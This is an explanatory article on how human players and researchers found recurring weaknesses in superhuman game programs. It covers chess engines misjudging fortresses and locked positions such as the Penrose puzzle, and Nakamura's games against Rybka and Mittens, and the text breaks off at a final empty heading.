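# How human players found weaknesses in superhuman chess, StarCraft II and Dota 2 programs

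## How the chess, StarCraft and Dota programs play, and what a blind spot is

Chess programs have played better than the best humans for more than two decades. In 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The same year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a rating (a measure of playing strength based on game results) above 99.8% of ranked StarCraft II players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). That puts AlphaStar among the top players, though not clearly above the best humans.

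Humans have still found ways to beat or draw with these programs, and some of those ways work more than once. A *blind spot* is a kind of position or strategy that a program repeatedly handles badly, although it is far stronger than its opponents overall. An *exploit* is a way of playing that wins or draws because of a blind spot. The best-documented cases are fortresses and locked positions in chess, the public's wins over OpenAI's Dota 2 bots, and the defeats of AlphaStar. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) notes that superhuman Go programs have also proved vulnerable to attacks designed against them.

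### The three games

In chess, two players take turns moving on a board that both see in full. A position offers about 35 legal moves on average, and a game lasts around 80 moves, counting each side's moves separately. Nothing depends on luck, so every position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. Researchers have computed that result for all endgames with up to seven pieces, but nobody knows it for the full game. Draws matter a good deal in what follows, especially those under the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

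Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft II is a war game, usually played one against one. Each player picks one of three "races" (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units, sends workers to gather resources, and spends the resources on buildings and an army. Both players act continuously rather than in turns, typically for about ten minutes and sometimes for up to an hour. A player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and has to send scouts to learn what the opponent is building. At each step AlphaStar has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions.

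Dota 2, made by Valve, is played by two teams of five. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy base. Heroes buy equipment with gold, which they earn mostly by killing the small computer-controlled soldiers that walk towards each base. Fog hides whatever a team's own units and buildings cannot see. Games run in real time and last about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five played a restricted version with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items that let one player control several units.

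### How each program chooses what to do

Most of these programs contain a neural network that outputs a *policy*, a *value*, or both. The policy indicates which moves or actions look best, and the value estimates who will win from a given situation. The chess programs also use *search*, which means they look ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move.

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine (a chess-playing program), relies mainly on search. It uses *alpha-beta search*, which examines very many positions and discards lines that cannot change the choice of move. Suppose Stockfish has found that move A leads at worst to an equal game. It then examines move B and finds that the opponent can reply by winning Stockfish's queen. It can drop B without examining the other replies, because this one already makes B worse than A. Discarding lines matters because their number grows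 so fast with depth. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that Stockfish at that time searched 70 million positions a second. With 35 possible moves in each position, searching every line six moves deep at that speed would take about 26 seconds, and searching every line eight moves deep would take about nine hours. Stockfish gets much deeper only by discarding lines, and some of its shortcuts rest on assumptions. One shortcut assumes that a player always has a move that is better than passing, which is true in most positions but false in some where neither side has anything useful to do.

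Stockfish evaluates the position at the end of each line it searches. Until version 12, it did this using handwritten features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Since then it has used a small neural network, which Sadmine, Husna and Müller describe in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* as a shallow network of four layers, optimised for speed on an ordinary processor.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, spends its time the other way round. It examined about 80,000 positions a second in the 2017 tests, roughly a thousandth of Stockfish's number, and used a large network to pick them. It did not lose a game in a 100-game match against the 2016 Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program on the same plan. Both use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which proceeds in steps called *simulations*. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree of moves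 examined so far. At every position s on the way, it takes the move a with the highest total Q(s,a) + U(s,a). Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, and U is a bonus:

U(s,a) = C · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

P is the policy's probability for the move, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move, and C is a factor that grows slowly during the search. When the walk reaches a new position, the network estimates its value and the program updates the averages along the path. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

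A calculation with this formula shows how blind spots can arise. Suppose a position has a favourite move (P = 0.6, Q = 0.5) and an odd-looking one that no simulation has tried (P = 0.01, and Q starts at 0). If we ignore the other moves and hold C at 1, the odd move's total overtakes the favourite's only after about 2,600 simulations. If the policy gives it 0.001 instead, that takes about 250,000. Making P ten times too low therefore requires about a hundred times as many simulations, so the search may never seriously examine a good move that the policy rates as very unlikely. Alpha-beta search has a different weakness. It tries the odd move early on, but it misses a plan whose benefits appear only beyond the depth it reaches.

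Search makes chess programs much stronger on average. Zahavy and colleagues rated AlphaZero's policy, playing without search, about 1,000 points below the full program. Sadmine and colleagues compared Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero with the known results of endgames of three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish's network gave up the win in 1.47% of won positions and the draw in 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela Chess Zero's network. Both made far fewer mistakes with a search of up to 400 positions, which the researchers tested in four endgames. The engines were 2023 versions with their strength capped for the comparison, and the endgames are far simpler than a normal middlegame.

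AlphaStar and OpenAI Five choose actions without searching ahead. AlphaStar's network takes in a list of the units it can see and outputs what to do, with which units, where, and when to act next. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes this network as the source of all the program's behaviour. OpenAI Five's network, with about 159 million parameters, picks an action on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. Five copies of it run the five heroes, and hand-written scripts handle some chores, including the order in which heroes buy equipment. OpenAI (2018) states that its Dota 2 bots do not use search. Both networks have a memory of the game so far, which may carry something like a plan, but neither program checks an action against the opponent's best reply before playing it, so if the policy chooses a wrong action, the program plays it.

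### Self-play and the situations it never reaches

In *self-play* a program learns from games against itself or its own earlier versions. AlphaZero began with random moves. After each game, training moved the network's value for every position towards the actual result, and its policy towards the moves the search had preferred. The improved network then played the next games. OpenAI Five learned the same way but without search, and in 2018 it played 180 years' worth of games a day. AlphaStar, by contrast, was first trained to imitate human games. DeepMind then had it play in a *league*, in which many agents with different aims play one another.

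The *training distribution* is the range of situations a program met in training, weighted by how often it met them. However many games the program plays, that range covers only a tiny fraction of the game. With 35 choices a move and 80 moves, chess allows something like 10¹²³ sequences. A network can judge a position well without having seen it, by generalising from similar ones. But the program's own choices also determine which games get played, so a position that arises only when one side does something the program would never do turns up rarely or not at all. Such a position is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike what the program met in training.

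Berner and colleagues describe how this happens. In Dota 2, heroes can kill a powerful neutral monster, Roshan, for a reward. Early in training the agents were too weak to fight Roshan, so they learned never to go near it. They still avoided it once they were strong enough, and so didn't play the games that would have taught them to fight it. OpenAI gave Roshan random health in training, sometimes almost none, so that agents would occasionally succeed. Vinyals and colleagues give a similar example from StarCraft II. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse whenever it tries air units, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct decisions that make air units effective. Imitating humans was partly a way around this problem.

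In chess, this problem is smaller at the start of a game than later. In its training games, AlphaZero chose each of the first 30 moves at random, with probability proportional to how often its search had visited that move, and after that it always played its preferred move. Training therefore covered some odd openings, but far fewer of the odd middlegames that two good players would have to build together over many moves.

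### Average strength and exploitability

Results against a range of opponents measure a program's average strength. *Exploitability* is how badly the program does against the opponent best suited to beat it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it in terms of the gap between the score that perfect play would guarantee and the score the program gets against its *best response*, the strategy that does the most damage to it. A perfect player has a gap of zero.

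Suppose there are two programs, A and B, for an even game with no draws, where perfect play guarantees 50 wins in 100 games. Each plays 100 games against the same ordinary opponents. A beats the 99 who use familiar strategies and loses to the one who uses a rare strategy, R, while B wins 90 games. On the usual Elo scale, the rating system of chess, A is about 800 points above its opponents and B about 380, so A looks much stronger. But suppose R beats A every time, so anyone who learns R can always beat A, while the worst strategy for B still leaves it 45 wins in 100. Against its worst strategy, A then falls 50 wins short of the guaranteed 50, the largest possible gap, and B falls 5 short.

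A's record cannot show this, because one loss in 100 might be a slip that would not happen again, or it might be R. The record also depends on the opponents. A scores 99% against a field in which one player in 100 uses R, and that figure drops once R becomes popular, even if the program stays the same. AlphaStar played its rated games under an anonymous account, so opponents could not prepare for it, and Vinyals and colleagues write that such games do not directly measure how it would stand up to exploitation under repeated play. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about hidden-information games, where testing against a fixed set of opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' particular flaws but remain open to attack themselves.

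The strict definition is too harsh to be useful for chess. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with a single losing line is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns, since anyone who knows the line wins every time. They propose measuring how hard the exploit is to find by how much training an attacking program needs. The equivalent for human opponents would be how many people tried, for how long, and how much skill they needed.

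Self-play does not necessarily find R, even though the program keeps training to beat its latest version. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, every early version of a program plays rock. Training then produces a version that plays paper, which beats every past version in 100 games out of 100. It would lose every game to scissors, but no past version played scissors. If training continues, a later version may play scissors and the one after that may play rock again, so that each version beats the one before but the program returns to its original strategy.

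A game is *transitive* if a player who beats B also beats everyone B beats. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard exception (*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that any two-player symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. It points out that self-play relies on the transitive part, because it assumes that a program that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. To guard against cycles, OpenAI played 80% of training games against the current version and 20% against past ones. This stops a program from forgetting how to beat its old versions, but it cannot supply an opponent that plays unlike any version so far. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of someone who has watched only rock and paper, who will conclude that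 rock is simply worse and cannot learn from those games that scissors exists.

It is less clear how far this carries over to chess. Balduzzi and colleagues expect cycles mostly in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as StarCraft. Zahavy and colleagues suspect that chess is transitive, which would explain why cleverer ways of choosing training opponents gained them little. A chess program can still have gaps in its experience, but they are more likely to involve a type of position than a style of play.

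### Three explanations, and what each predicts

The simplest explanation for a blind spot is a *narrow training distribution*, meaning that the program plays a situation badly because it rarely came up in training. If that is right, training on the situations where the program failed should fix the problem, and should also improve its play in similar situations it did not train on.

The *limited search* explanation is that the program could find the right move with its existing network, but its look-ahead stops too soon or explores the wrong moves. More search should then fix the failure without retraining. This is easy to test in a chess engine by giving it ten or a hundred times longer to search, but hard to test in AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, which have no search to increase.

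On the *missing concept* view, the program lacks a general idea that people use. A person who sees that the pawns block every route through a position knows that an extra rook is worth nothing there, wherever the pawns stand. A program without that idea might learn to judge particular boards correctly and still misjudge the next one. More training or search should therefore not fix the failure beyond the exact cases shown, so the program needs to be tested on variations that the trainers held back.

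The three accounts can overlap. Networks get whatever concepts they have from training, so a missing concept may only mean that the examples were too few or too alike. Search in AlphaZero follows the policy, so a policy with a gap in its training will also misdirect the search. Timbers and colleagues found an example of all this. They trained their own AlphaZero for Go, then trained an attacking program against it. The attacker learned to win however many simulations AlphaZero used, although it took significantly longer to learn how when there were more simulations. AlphaZero would pass, ending the game, on a nearly full board that it valued as a certain win but that the computer's scoring counted as a loss. Its policy gave passing a very low probability, so the search hardly considered the move until the end, and then gave it the wrong value. In one instance a longer search lowered the estimate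 from 1.0 to 0.23, but the program still passed because the move had already collected so many visits. Timbers and colleagues' best guess is that self-play had produced such boards only at the very start of training. The example has a weakness, because human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win.

### Three grades of repair

Developers often report that they have fixed a weakness, but the claim can mean quite different things. The weakest version is that *the one exploit no longer works*, meaning that the program copes when someone repeats the moves or strategy that won before. This is easy to check but proves little, since the program may have learned an answer to only that sequence.

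A better repair also *stops variations of the original exploit*, such as the same idea with the pawns on other squares, or the same attack with different units or at a different time. Testers need to check this with variations that weren't used in the retraining, and the result depends on how much those variations differ from the original. A program that lacks a concept would pass the test for the lowest grade of repair and fail this one.

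The highest grade is that *humans have tried again and failed*. People are good at this kind of test because they try more than the variations the developers thought of. The test requires many players with the skill and a reason to try, and developers who keep the repaired program open to challengers. Even if 100 new attempts all fail, the true chance of success could still be about 3% per attempt, because a 3% chance produces 100 straight failures about one time in 20.

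## Fortresses and locked positions that chess engines misjudge

The best-documented weakness of chess programs is misjudging drawn positions. In a *fortress*, the weaker side has a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break, so the game is a draw despite the stronger side's large advantage in material (the total value of a side's pieces). In a *locked position*, the pawns block each other so that neither side can make progress. Many fortresses are also locked positions. Engines often score both as easy wins, while human players often recognise them quickly because they notice that the extra pieces have no way in.

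### The Penrose position

The most famous example is a puzzle that the mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose put forward in 2017. In the diagram, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's (k for king, q for queen, r for rook, b for bishop, p for pawn). It is White's turn.

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  p  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6  k  p  P  .  .  .  .  .
5  q  r  p  .  b  .  .  .
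4  r  p  P  .  .  b  .  .
3  p  P  .  .  .  .  b  .
2  P  .  .  .  K  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

Anyone can load the position into a chess engine using the text code 8/p7/kpP5/qrp1b3/rpP2b2/pP4b1/P3K3/8. White's king stands on e2 (column e, row 2). White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. On the usual scale, where a pawn counts 1, a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, Black is 29 points ahead.

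White still draws. Black's own pieces hem in the queen and both rooks, and the king's only exit is b7, which White's pawn on c6 guards. Black's pawns cannot advance either, so only the three bishops can move. Bishops move diagonally, so each stays on squares of one colour, and these three are all on dark squares. White's king and pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops cannot capture a pawn or give check. White only has to keep moving the king from one light square to another, and there is always such a move.

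White has seven legal moves at the start. The four diagonal king moves all draw, and the three pawn moves all lose. Two of the pawn moves capture a rook but break the wall and let the queen out. The third pushes the c6 pawn to c7, where a bishop takes it, and Black's king can then leave through b7.

### Why an engine scores it as a win

The first cause is how engines evaluate the position at the end of each line. Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation added up material and then adjusted for activity, roughly how many squares each piece can reach. A queen with no moves lost some points for that, but far fewer than the nine it was worth. Later neural networks learned from positions in which a side with an extra queen and two rooks almost always wins. Copeland, in *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand*, calls the neural-network engines less materialistic than the older ones but still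 poor at judging positions where extra material has no effect. Engines can easily mark down a trapped piece that is about to be captured, but have much more trouble with one that can neither be captured nor escape, like Black's queen here.

Search does not correct the evaluation. After White moves the king, Black has 19 legal moves, all with bishops, and none of them changes the material. Black is still 29 points ahead after 10, 20 or 30 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). An engine chooses between lines by comparing the scores at their ends. Every line that leaves the wall alone ends with a similarly large advantage for Black, so the comparison does not reveal that the advantage is useless.

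Only the rules about draws can change the score. An engine counts a repeated position as a draw, but Black can avoid repeating for a long time, since the three bishops can stand on the 26 free dark squares in 2,600 different ways. The fifty-move rule will eventually end the game, but it applies only after 100 half-moves. With four king moves for White and 19 bishop moves for Black at each turn, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of that length. Engines discard most lines, but they also tend to cut short quiet lines, which have no captures or checks, and the drawing line has only quiet moves. The score therefore stays high until the players have made enough of these moves for the search to reach the draw, and then it falls towards zero.

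Computing power is not really the limit, though, because those 10⁹⁴ sequences keep passing through the same positions. White's king has 23 light squares available, so the king and the bishops have only about 120,000 arrangements, counting whose turn it is. An engine that stored each arrangement together with the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move would need only about 12 million entries. General-purpose engines mostly leave out the half-move count when they store a position, because including it would make them analyse the same position many times in ordinary games.

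Monte Carlo tree search has trouble with the position too. Zahavy and colleagues examined a version of AlphaZero that they had trained on a reduced budget. Its network rated the moves about equally and valued the position as a win for White. After searching, the program valued it as a loss. Counting material can't explain the first error, since White has almost none. More likely, self-play had never produced a similar position, so the network's value was close to arbitrary.

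### What Penrose wanted to show

Penrose has argued since his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind* that human understanding involves something no computer program can reproduce. According to Zahavy and colleagues, his aim for the puzzle was to "learn more about the uniqueness of the human brain". The puzzle suits his argument because a person can see that the colours of the squares decide the result and stop calculating, while an engine examines millions of positions and gets the answer wrong.

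Zahavy and colleagues reply that these puzzles involve no fundamental or incomputable problem. They think AlphaZero fails because the positions are unlike those it trained on and because it rarely tries the moves that would help it improve, both familiar problems in machine learning. They support this by retraining AlphaZero on such positions.

A computer can also prove the draw more directly. A programmer lists the 120,000 arrangements in which the wall is intact and White's king is on a light square. The program then checks that whenever White is to move, at least one king move leads to another arrangement on the list, and that whenever Black is to move, every legal move does. Both conditions hold, so White can stay on the list forever and never be checkmated. An ordinary laptop could do this in seconds.

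The puzzle is still some evidence about human thought. The person thought to look for a set of positions that Black cannot force White to leave. A standard engine does not look for one, and here the human method is better. But a programmer can write that idea into a program, so the puzzle supports a much weaker claim than Penrose's.

### How small changes affect the verdict

Zahavy and colleagues altered the Penrose position piece by piece and commented on how Stockfish judged the resulting positions. They used a web version that runs below full strength, so a stronger set-up might judge some of them better. Every position in the table is a draw.

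| Black's pieces, besides the king and the five pawns | Stockfish's verdict |
|---|---|
| Queen, two rooks, three bishops (the original) | Black is winning |
| Queen, two rooks, two bishops | Wrong |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop | Draw |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop, three more pawns on the f-file | Draw |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop, four more pawns on the f-file | Wrong |
| Three rooks, three bishops | Black is winning |
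| Three rooks, two bishops | Black is winning |
| Three rooks, one bishop | Draw |

They suggest that engines misjudge positions beyond some threshold of material, but their own examples count against this. Stockfish got the position wrong when Black was 22 points ahead with three rooks and two bishops, but right when Black was 23 points ahead with a queen, two rooks and one bishop.

The number of free moves Black has fits the table better. A single bishop has 26 squares to stand on, while two bishops can be placed in 325 ways and three in 2,600. With one bishop, Black soon runs out of new positions, and the search can reach a repetition, which it scores as a draw. Extra pawns on the f-file also give Black more moves before that happens. If this is right, Stockfish's correct verdicts come from search and do not show that it recognises a fortress. This is only a guess, because the table is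 short and the engine was weak. It could be tested by giving Stockfish more time, which should lead it to judge the positions with two bishops correctly before those with three.

Stockfish also made mistakes in White's favour. In one version, Black has no queen and White has nine light-squared bishops, which could not happen in a real game while White still has three pawns. The position is a draw because White cannot challenge the dark squares, but Stockfish scored it as a win for White. When each side had three bishops, with White's and Black's on opposite colours, Stockfish correctly scored the position as a draw.

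A second drawn position by Penrose shows how much can depend on one piece. White has a king and five pawns against a king, a knight, three bishops and five pawns, but most of Black's pieces are stuck in a corner and only one bishop is free to roam. Without the free bishop White wins, and Stockfish judged this easily. Without one of the stuck bishops Black wins, because Black's king gets out. Adding a black pawn on a7 leaves the position a draw but shuts in Black's king. Stockfish then judged it more easily, probably because Black is close to having no legal move, which would be *stalemate*, an immediate draw that a search can find. Replacing the free bishop with pawns, so that the pawns are locked on both sides of the board, also made the position easier for Stockfish to judge.

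In another version, White has a knight on b6 that stops Black from keeping the fortress, and White's king can capture a pawn and win. Stockfish scored this position as a draw. Scoring every blocked-looking position closer to a draw therefore wouldn't fix an engine's evaluation, because some of those positions are wins.

### Evaluations that stop rising

Well before neural networks entered chess engines, Guid and Bratko (2012) tried to detect fortresses from the engine's own scores in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*. One of their examples is a 1970 game in which László Hazai, in a losing position against Arshak Petrosian, put his queen where a knight could take it. Petrosian took it. Hazai then closed the kingside by giving up pawns, and Petrosian's queen had no way through against a lone bishop. Petrosian could have won by ignoring Hazai's queen and slowly bringing his king and knight round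 to capture a pawn on a5. All the leading engines of 2012 also took the queen.

After the position closed up, the engine Rybka gave White an advantage of between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every search depth from 2 to 20 half-moves. Guid and Bratko's method depends on the score staying this steady. In a won position, the score usually rises with depth because a deeper search finds further progress, such as another captured pawn. A fortress allows no progress, so the score barely changes. Several different moves also tend to receive the same score, because none of them makes progress. In a simple fortress with few pieces, Rybka's five best moves had nearly identical scores from depth 9 onwards.

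They tested the idea on 12 fortresses from Mark Dvoretsky's *Endgame Manual*, a standard textbook, using the leading engines Rybka and Houdini. In all 12, the scores levelled off at some depth, though Houdini's still fluctuated slightly. This is promising but not yet a working detector, because they didn't measure how often scores also level off in winning positions. They wrote that a statistically significant test was still to come.

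Another experiment in the same paper tested a 2006 version of Rybka on king and rook against a lone king, which is an easy win. Once it searched four or more half-moves deep, the program gave every won position of this kind the same score, 4.92, so it could not tell which positions were closer to checkmate. Searching ten half-moves deep, it failed to win 19 of 100 games that started 16 moves from checkmate against perfect defence. With a search of only two half-moves, its scores rose as the games went on and it won every game. Later versions didn't have this problem, but it shows that a flat score can mean either that no progress is possible or that the evaluation doesn't register the progress that is possible.

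Guid and Bratko also looked for the opposite mistake, where an engine misses the way into a position that resembles a fortress. In their example, White wins only by giving up two of the last three pawns. Under normal settings, Rybka did not choose the first sacrifice even at a depth of 30 half-moves. When they made it calculate an exact score for every legal move instead of discarding the ones that looked worse, the sacrifice became its first choice after it reached depth 17. The sacrifice's score had been rising since the shallowest searches, even while it was lower than the other moves' scores. They therefore recommend that when the best line's score stops rising, the engine should analyse every move and give more time to any whose score is still rising. In this example, analysing all moves to depth 12 took less than ten seconds on a computer of that time.

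They present this mainly as help for people who analyse with an engine, such as correspondence chess players, who have days for each move. They warn these players that a line may not be winning if its score stays high but stops growing. They also speculate that Monte Carlo tree search might detect fortresses. The older form of that search played random games to the end, so it would have reached the draws. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero replace those games with a network's estimate of the position's value, and a wrong estimate hides the draw again.

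### The right move and the right judgement

It's hard to test engines on fortresses without a precise definition of one. In the TalkChess forum post *Formal definition of fortresses*, Steingrimsson asked whether anyone had a formal definition and quoted an informal list of common features: useful pawn breakthroughs are not possible, the stronger side's pawns are firmly blocked, and its king cannot get in. These features help a human, but a program still needs a way to decide whether a breakthrough is possible, which is the hard part.

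Hedinn Steingrimsson, an Icelandic grandmaster and researcher, then tested Leela Chess Zero in a 2021 study. He collected positions in which only one move leads the defender to a fortress, and altered known fortresses by adding or removing pieces. An extra bishop for the attacker often makes no difference to a fortress, but a program that evaluates positions by their resemblance to ordinary games will rate the defender's chances lower. He ran several of Leela's networks on these positions with up to 1 million simulations. Leela's search is guided by the probability that the network's policy gives each move, and a search that long should examine even a one-in-a-thousand move in depth. If Leela still doesn't choose the move, the network's evaluation of the positions that follow is probably wrong.

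Zahavy and colleagues cite the study as evidence that modern engines such as Leela still misjudge some positions, and they reuse several from it. In one, attributed to William Rudolph, White has two bishops against two rooks and a bishop, with eight pawns each, and gives up one bishop with check. If Black takes it, White's pawns advance with four checks in a row, and Black's king captures the other bishop as it retreats. White's next pawn move completes a wall. Black is ahead by two rooks and a bishop, but none of these pieces can get through.

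The line takes 11 half-moves, and Black has almost no choice in it. A modern engine searches that far almost at once. But White ends the line 13 points behind, compared with 7 at the start. An engine that scores by material will therefore reject the only sequence that saves the game, even though it has examined all of it. Searching deeper helps only if the engine reaches a draw by repetition or the fifty-move rule, many moves later.

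An engine can play the right move while wrongly scoring the position as lost, because it scores the other moves even lower. It can also pick the right move by luck. In the Penrose position, four of the seven legal moves draw, so a program that moved at random would choose correctly 57% of the time. Lucky guesses are less likely in Steingrimsson's positions, which have only one good move. Finding the right move is enough for a player who only wants to avoid losing, but someone using the engine to analyse a game also needs an accurate evaluation. So does the engine itself when it decides, many moves earlier, whether to aim for the fortress.

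Zahavy and colleagues used separate tests for finding moves and judging results. Their "Challenge set" has 15 puzzles in which the program must find every correct move. Their "Penrose set" has 53 positions in which it must judge the result. A loss counts as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1, and an answer within 0.25 is correct. One of Steingrimsson's ideas appears in both sets. In the Challenge set, White must arrange a knight, a bishop and two pawns so that the king can hide on g7, while Black promotes a pawn to a queen. The Penrose set contains the position three White moves later, when Black has the queen but can't win.

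The Penrose set has a weakness as a test. By my count of its published solutions, 46 of the 53 positions are draws.

A program that answered "draw" every time would therefore score 87%. A high score shows that material does not mislead an engine, but only the other seven positions test whether it can tell a fortress from a win.

### How newer engines judge these positions

Even the best engines that Zahavy and colleagues tested scored well below 87%. They gave each engine 16 processor threads and either 2 or 20 minutes per move. Stockfish 8, from 2016, judged 30% of the Penrose set correctly at 2 minutes per move and 32% at 20. Stockfish 15, from 2022, scored 42% and 57%. Crystal, a modified Stockfish, scored 54% and 58%. AlphaZero misjudged more than half of the set.

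With ten times as much thinking time, Stockfish 15 got about eight more positions right, as the limited search explanation predicts. It still got 23 wrong, and 20 minutes is far longer than an engine gets in most games. On the Challenge set, the extra time raised its score only from 47% to 51%. People chose the positions in both sets because engines fail on them, so these percentages don't measure how often an engine goes wrong in normal play.

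Engines have become stronger since then. In 2025 a version of Leela Chess Zero tuned to start without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in a series of fast online games, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025). The weakness has persisted through much of this progress. Players reported in 2025 that Stockfish still scored a simple locked position, in which White's extra rooks could achieve nothing, as a clear win until someone played enough moves to bring the fifty-move draw close. They found Leela no better. These reports are weaker evidence than the 2023 tests because they are informal and don't give the engine's version or search depth. Copeland warns that engines' verdicts on such positions vary with version and depth, and that a powerful computer with enough time may solve some of them.

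The problem persists partly because of how Stockfish's developers choose improvements. They accept a change to its play only after the new version has done at least about as well as the old one in a long series of games between them. Fortresses decide few of those games, while code that looks for them takes time in every position. A fortress detector can therefore make Stockfish better at the Penrose position but slightly worse at winning games, in which case the developers would reject it.

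## Human players who lock the position against an engine

Engines score many locked positions wrongly, but to exploit this in a real game, a person first has to survive against an opponent that calculates far better until the pawns are blocked. Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster who excels at fast chess, did this in 2008 and beat Rybka, the top engine of the time.

### Nakamura against Rybka

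Hikaru Nakamura and the engine Rybka played on the Internet Chess Club, a website where strong players often took on engines. Each side had three minutes for the whole game, with no *increment* (extra time added after each move), and the game lasted 271 moves, so each player had an average of about two-thirds of a second per move. The time limit and the move count both appear in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, by Copeland, who watched these battles live, and in *Nakamura CRUSHES Rybka in 271 Moves (+ Video)*, by michechess89. Copeland does not say what hardware Rybka ran on, so we can't work out from his account how deeply it was searching.

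Nakamura had Black and chose a dubious opening, the Grob Defence. He invited Rybka to gain space, and it pushed its pawns forward until they ran into his and blocked the board. He then traded each of his rooks for a bishop or knight, losing about four points of material on the usual scale. But rooks need open lines, and this position had none, so he gave up very little that he could use. Rybka was well ahead on material but could not break through.

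As the fifty-move draw approached, Rybka could avoid it only with a *pawn break*, a pawn move that challenges the blocked pawns and opens the position. It played one, which Copeland calls a serious error. Rybka could still have saved the game with a fortress of its own, but it was very short of time and didn't find it. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, apparently for fun, and gave checkmate.

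Rybka evidently found the draw in its search, since it opened the board with a pawn break to avoid it. It wrongly rated the position after the break as better than a draw. In the Penrose position, by contrast, search fails because the draw lies too far ahead.

Before this win, masters such as Nakamura and Rustemov had already scraped draws by closing the position, according to Copeland, who warns that his memory is slightly shaky. They improved by trial and error because the engine repeated the same strategic mistakes from game to game. The win therefore exploited a recurring weakness, though Copeland doesn't say how many games the masters lost while learning to use it.

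The clock probably helped Nakamura too. In a locked position a person can shuffle a piece back and forth almost without thinking, while the engine spends time on every move. If each side had had an hour, Rybka would still have had to choose between the draw and the pawn break, but it would have had a better chance of finding the fortress afterwards.

Rybka evaluated positions with handwritten rules and had no neural network. Its developer, Vasik Rajlich, first released it in 2005 and stopped work on it in 2011, years before AlphaZero. The game is evidence about an older kind of engine, and today's engines would have to be tested separately.

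### Contempt, or a penalty on draws

Engines normally score a draw as 0. Many have had a setting called *contempt*, which scores a draw slightly below 0 for the engine. This makes sense against weaker opponents, because a stronger player who accepts an early draw gives up half a point they would probably have won by playing on.

In a locked position, contempt makes the engine more likely to do what Rybka did. If every quiet move leads to a draw, an engine with contempt *c* scores those moves as −*c*, and it plays a pawn break whenever its score for the resulting position, *e*, is higher than −*c*. If the engine overrates that position by *m*, the true value is *e* − *m*, so it will play breaks that are worse than a draw by up to *m* + *c*.

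If the misjudged material *m* is two pawns and the contempt *c* is a quarter of a pawn, the engine may accept a position almost 2.25 pawns worse than a draw. Copeland doesn't mention a contempt setting in Rybka's case, and Rybka didn't need one to reject the draw. Contempt matters more when the engine correctly evaluates the break as slightly bad for itself, because it may then refuse a draw that it would otherwise take.

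A negative contempt setting would make an engine accept more draws, which would have saved Rybka. But the setting applies to every position, so the engine would also accept draws in positions it could win.

### The draw with Mittens

In January 2023 Chess.com released Mittens, a very strong program that appeared as a kitten with a listed rating of 1. Players started almost 40 million games against it that month, and Nakamura drew his game in 166 moves, according to Chess.com's page *Mittens*.

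Nakamura's game against Mittens was long, like his game against Rybka, but there is only weak evidence that he used the same method. Chess.com calls the game a slugfest and doesn't mention a locked position. In *Mittens and the End of Art*, the sportswriter Joe Posnanski writes that Nakamura barely held on for the draw and was unimpressed by how Mittens botched a winning position. That sounds more like saving a lost game than planning to lock the position.

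Chess.com has never said exactly what software Mittens ran, though its page puts the program level with the Komodo engine at full strength. Larry Kaufman, one of Komodo's authors, wrote in *'Mittens ChessBot' (Chess.com) Stuns Chessworld* (2023) that he had no inside information about Mittens. He guessed that Chess.com had changed some of Komodo's settings, which would have weakened it slightly.

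To estimate Mittens's rating, Kaufman started from the strongest of Chess.com's regular engine levels, which ran Komodo on a single processor thread without its neural network. A comparable version was rated 3448 on a list based on games between engines. He subtracted about 150 points because the program ran more slowly on the website, and another 100 or so because Mittens moved in about a second instead of using its full time, leaving roughly 3200. Another forum member thought that Mittens must have a neural network, because strong players found it much better than Chess.com's earlier bots. Kaufman replied that the results he had seen didn't support that.

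Even a rating of 3200 would put Mittens above any human, though engine ratings don't convert exactly into human ones. Mittens was still well below the best engines and lost both of its games against Stockfish 15. Nakamura therefore drew against a very strong program, but it probably wasn't a neural engine, and the game isn't clearly an example of locking the position.

### Equal terms against a neural engine

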